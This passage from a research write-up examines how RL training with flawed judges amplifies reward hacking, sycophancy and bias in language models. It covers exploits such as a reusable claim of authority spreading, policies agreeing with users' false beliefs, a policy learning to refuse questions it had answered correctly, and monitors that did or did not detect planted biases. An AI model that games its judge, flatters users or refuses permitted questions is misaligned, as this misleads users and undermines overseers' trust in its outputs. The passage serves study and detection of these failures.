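In the simplest case, the policy has one adjustable number for each of the three groups, and a softmax turns these into probabilities. The condition then reduces to 2e − 1 > 0, so exploits' share of accepted responses grows only if it is already more than half. Real policies share parameters across responses, which can change this threshold. In a simulation by Moya and colleagues, correctness rose when exploits started at 10% of accepted responses, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell throughout at 50%.

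Lyu and colleagues' winning patterns started at far below half of accepted responses. The claim of authority in the table, for example, started at about 6%. It probably spread anyway because the same text works on every problem, so rewarding it on one problem makes it more likely on all of them, whereas a correct answer to one problem is usually wrong for another.

Moya and colleagues also prove that accepted errors cannot be detected from the training record, because the prompts, responses, rewards and gradients would be identical if every accepted response were correct. Correctness labels from outside the record can help. In a digit-replacement task, a small language model trained with GRPO reached 99.4% acceptance but only 2.2% correctness. Correctness reached 95.2% when the training used labels for a quarter of the accepted responses to steer updates away from exploits.

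### Tone and other subtle preferences

The logic of exposure should carry over to tone, but the numbers won't. A friendly tone has no equivalent of a false-positive rate, because a friendly answer isn't wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a more general formula. Under light optimization, the change in how often a trait appears is proportional to

p(1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it),

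where p is how often the starting policy shows the trait. A friendly tone that appears in 30% of answers and adds 0.05 to the reward gives 0.0105. An exploit that appears in 2% of answers and adds 0.5 gives 0.0098. A slight bias toward a common trait can therefore change a policy as fast, at first, as a large bias toward a rare one.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether optimizing against scalar reward models makes agreement with users' false beliefs more or less common. On 30% to 40% of prompts, the average reward was higher for agreeing than for correcting the user. Best-of-n made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

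Training can also turn a difference in a judge's error rates into a larger difference in the policy's behavior. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, which used an answer key and a stronger model as gold, one judge rejected 84% of a policy's correct answers about the capitals of former states and 46% of those about present-day states. After training with that judge, the policy refused to answer 89% of the former-state questions and 5% of the present-day ones that it had previously answered correctly. In the same paper, rewarding long answers produced longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. The effect of rewarding a particular tone would probably also carry over to new questions, because tone, like length, doesn't depend on the question.

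The harm may be hard to see. The health policy that learned warm closings scored slightly higher on HealthBench than it had before training (43.2 versus 42.8), though the policy trained without the planted bias scored 47.4. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark, it did no worse than the policy trained without the bias. The planted bonus was worth half of the full rubric score, and a judge's natural bias toward warmth is probably much smaller.

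The formula can predict which direction tone will change, but not whether people will mind. A developer could test this by writing pairs of answers that differ only in tone and having both the judge and human raters choose between them. If the judge picks the warmer answer 60% of the time and people pick it 50% of the time, about 380 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At AlpacaFarm's prices, the human ratings would cost about $115. However, this method only tests traits that someone thought to include.

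Comparing outputs from early and late in training can reveal other traits. In the experiments with planted biases, an AI agent read the training logs without being told which habit earned the bonus. In one run, it estimated that warm closings began at step 75, close to the reference of step 68. Simpler monitors that looked at one step at a time raised no alarm on that run. The policy had exploited the bias in all six runs used for this test, so the agent's false-alarm rate is unknown.
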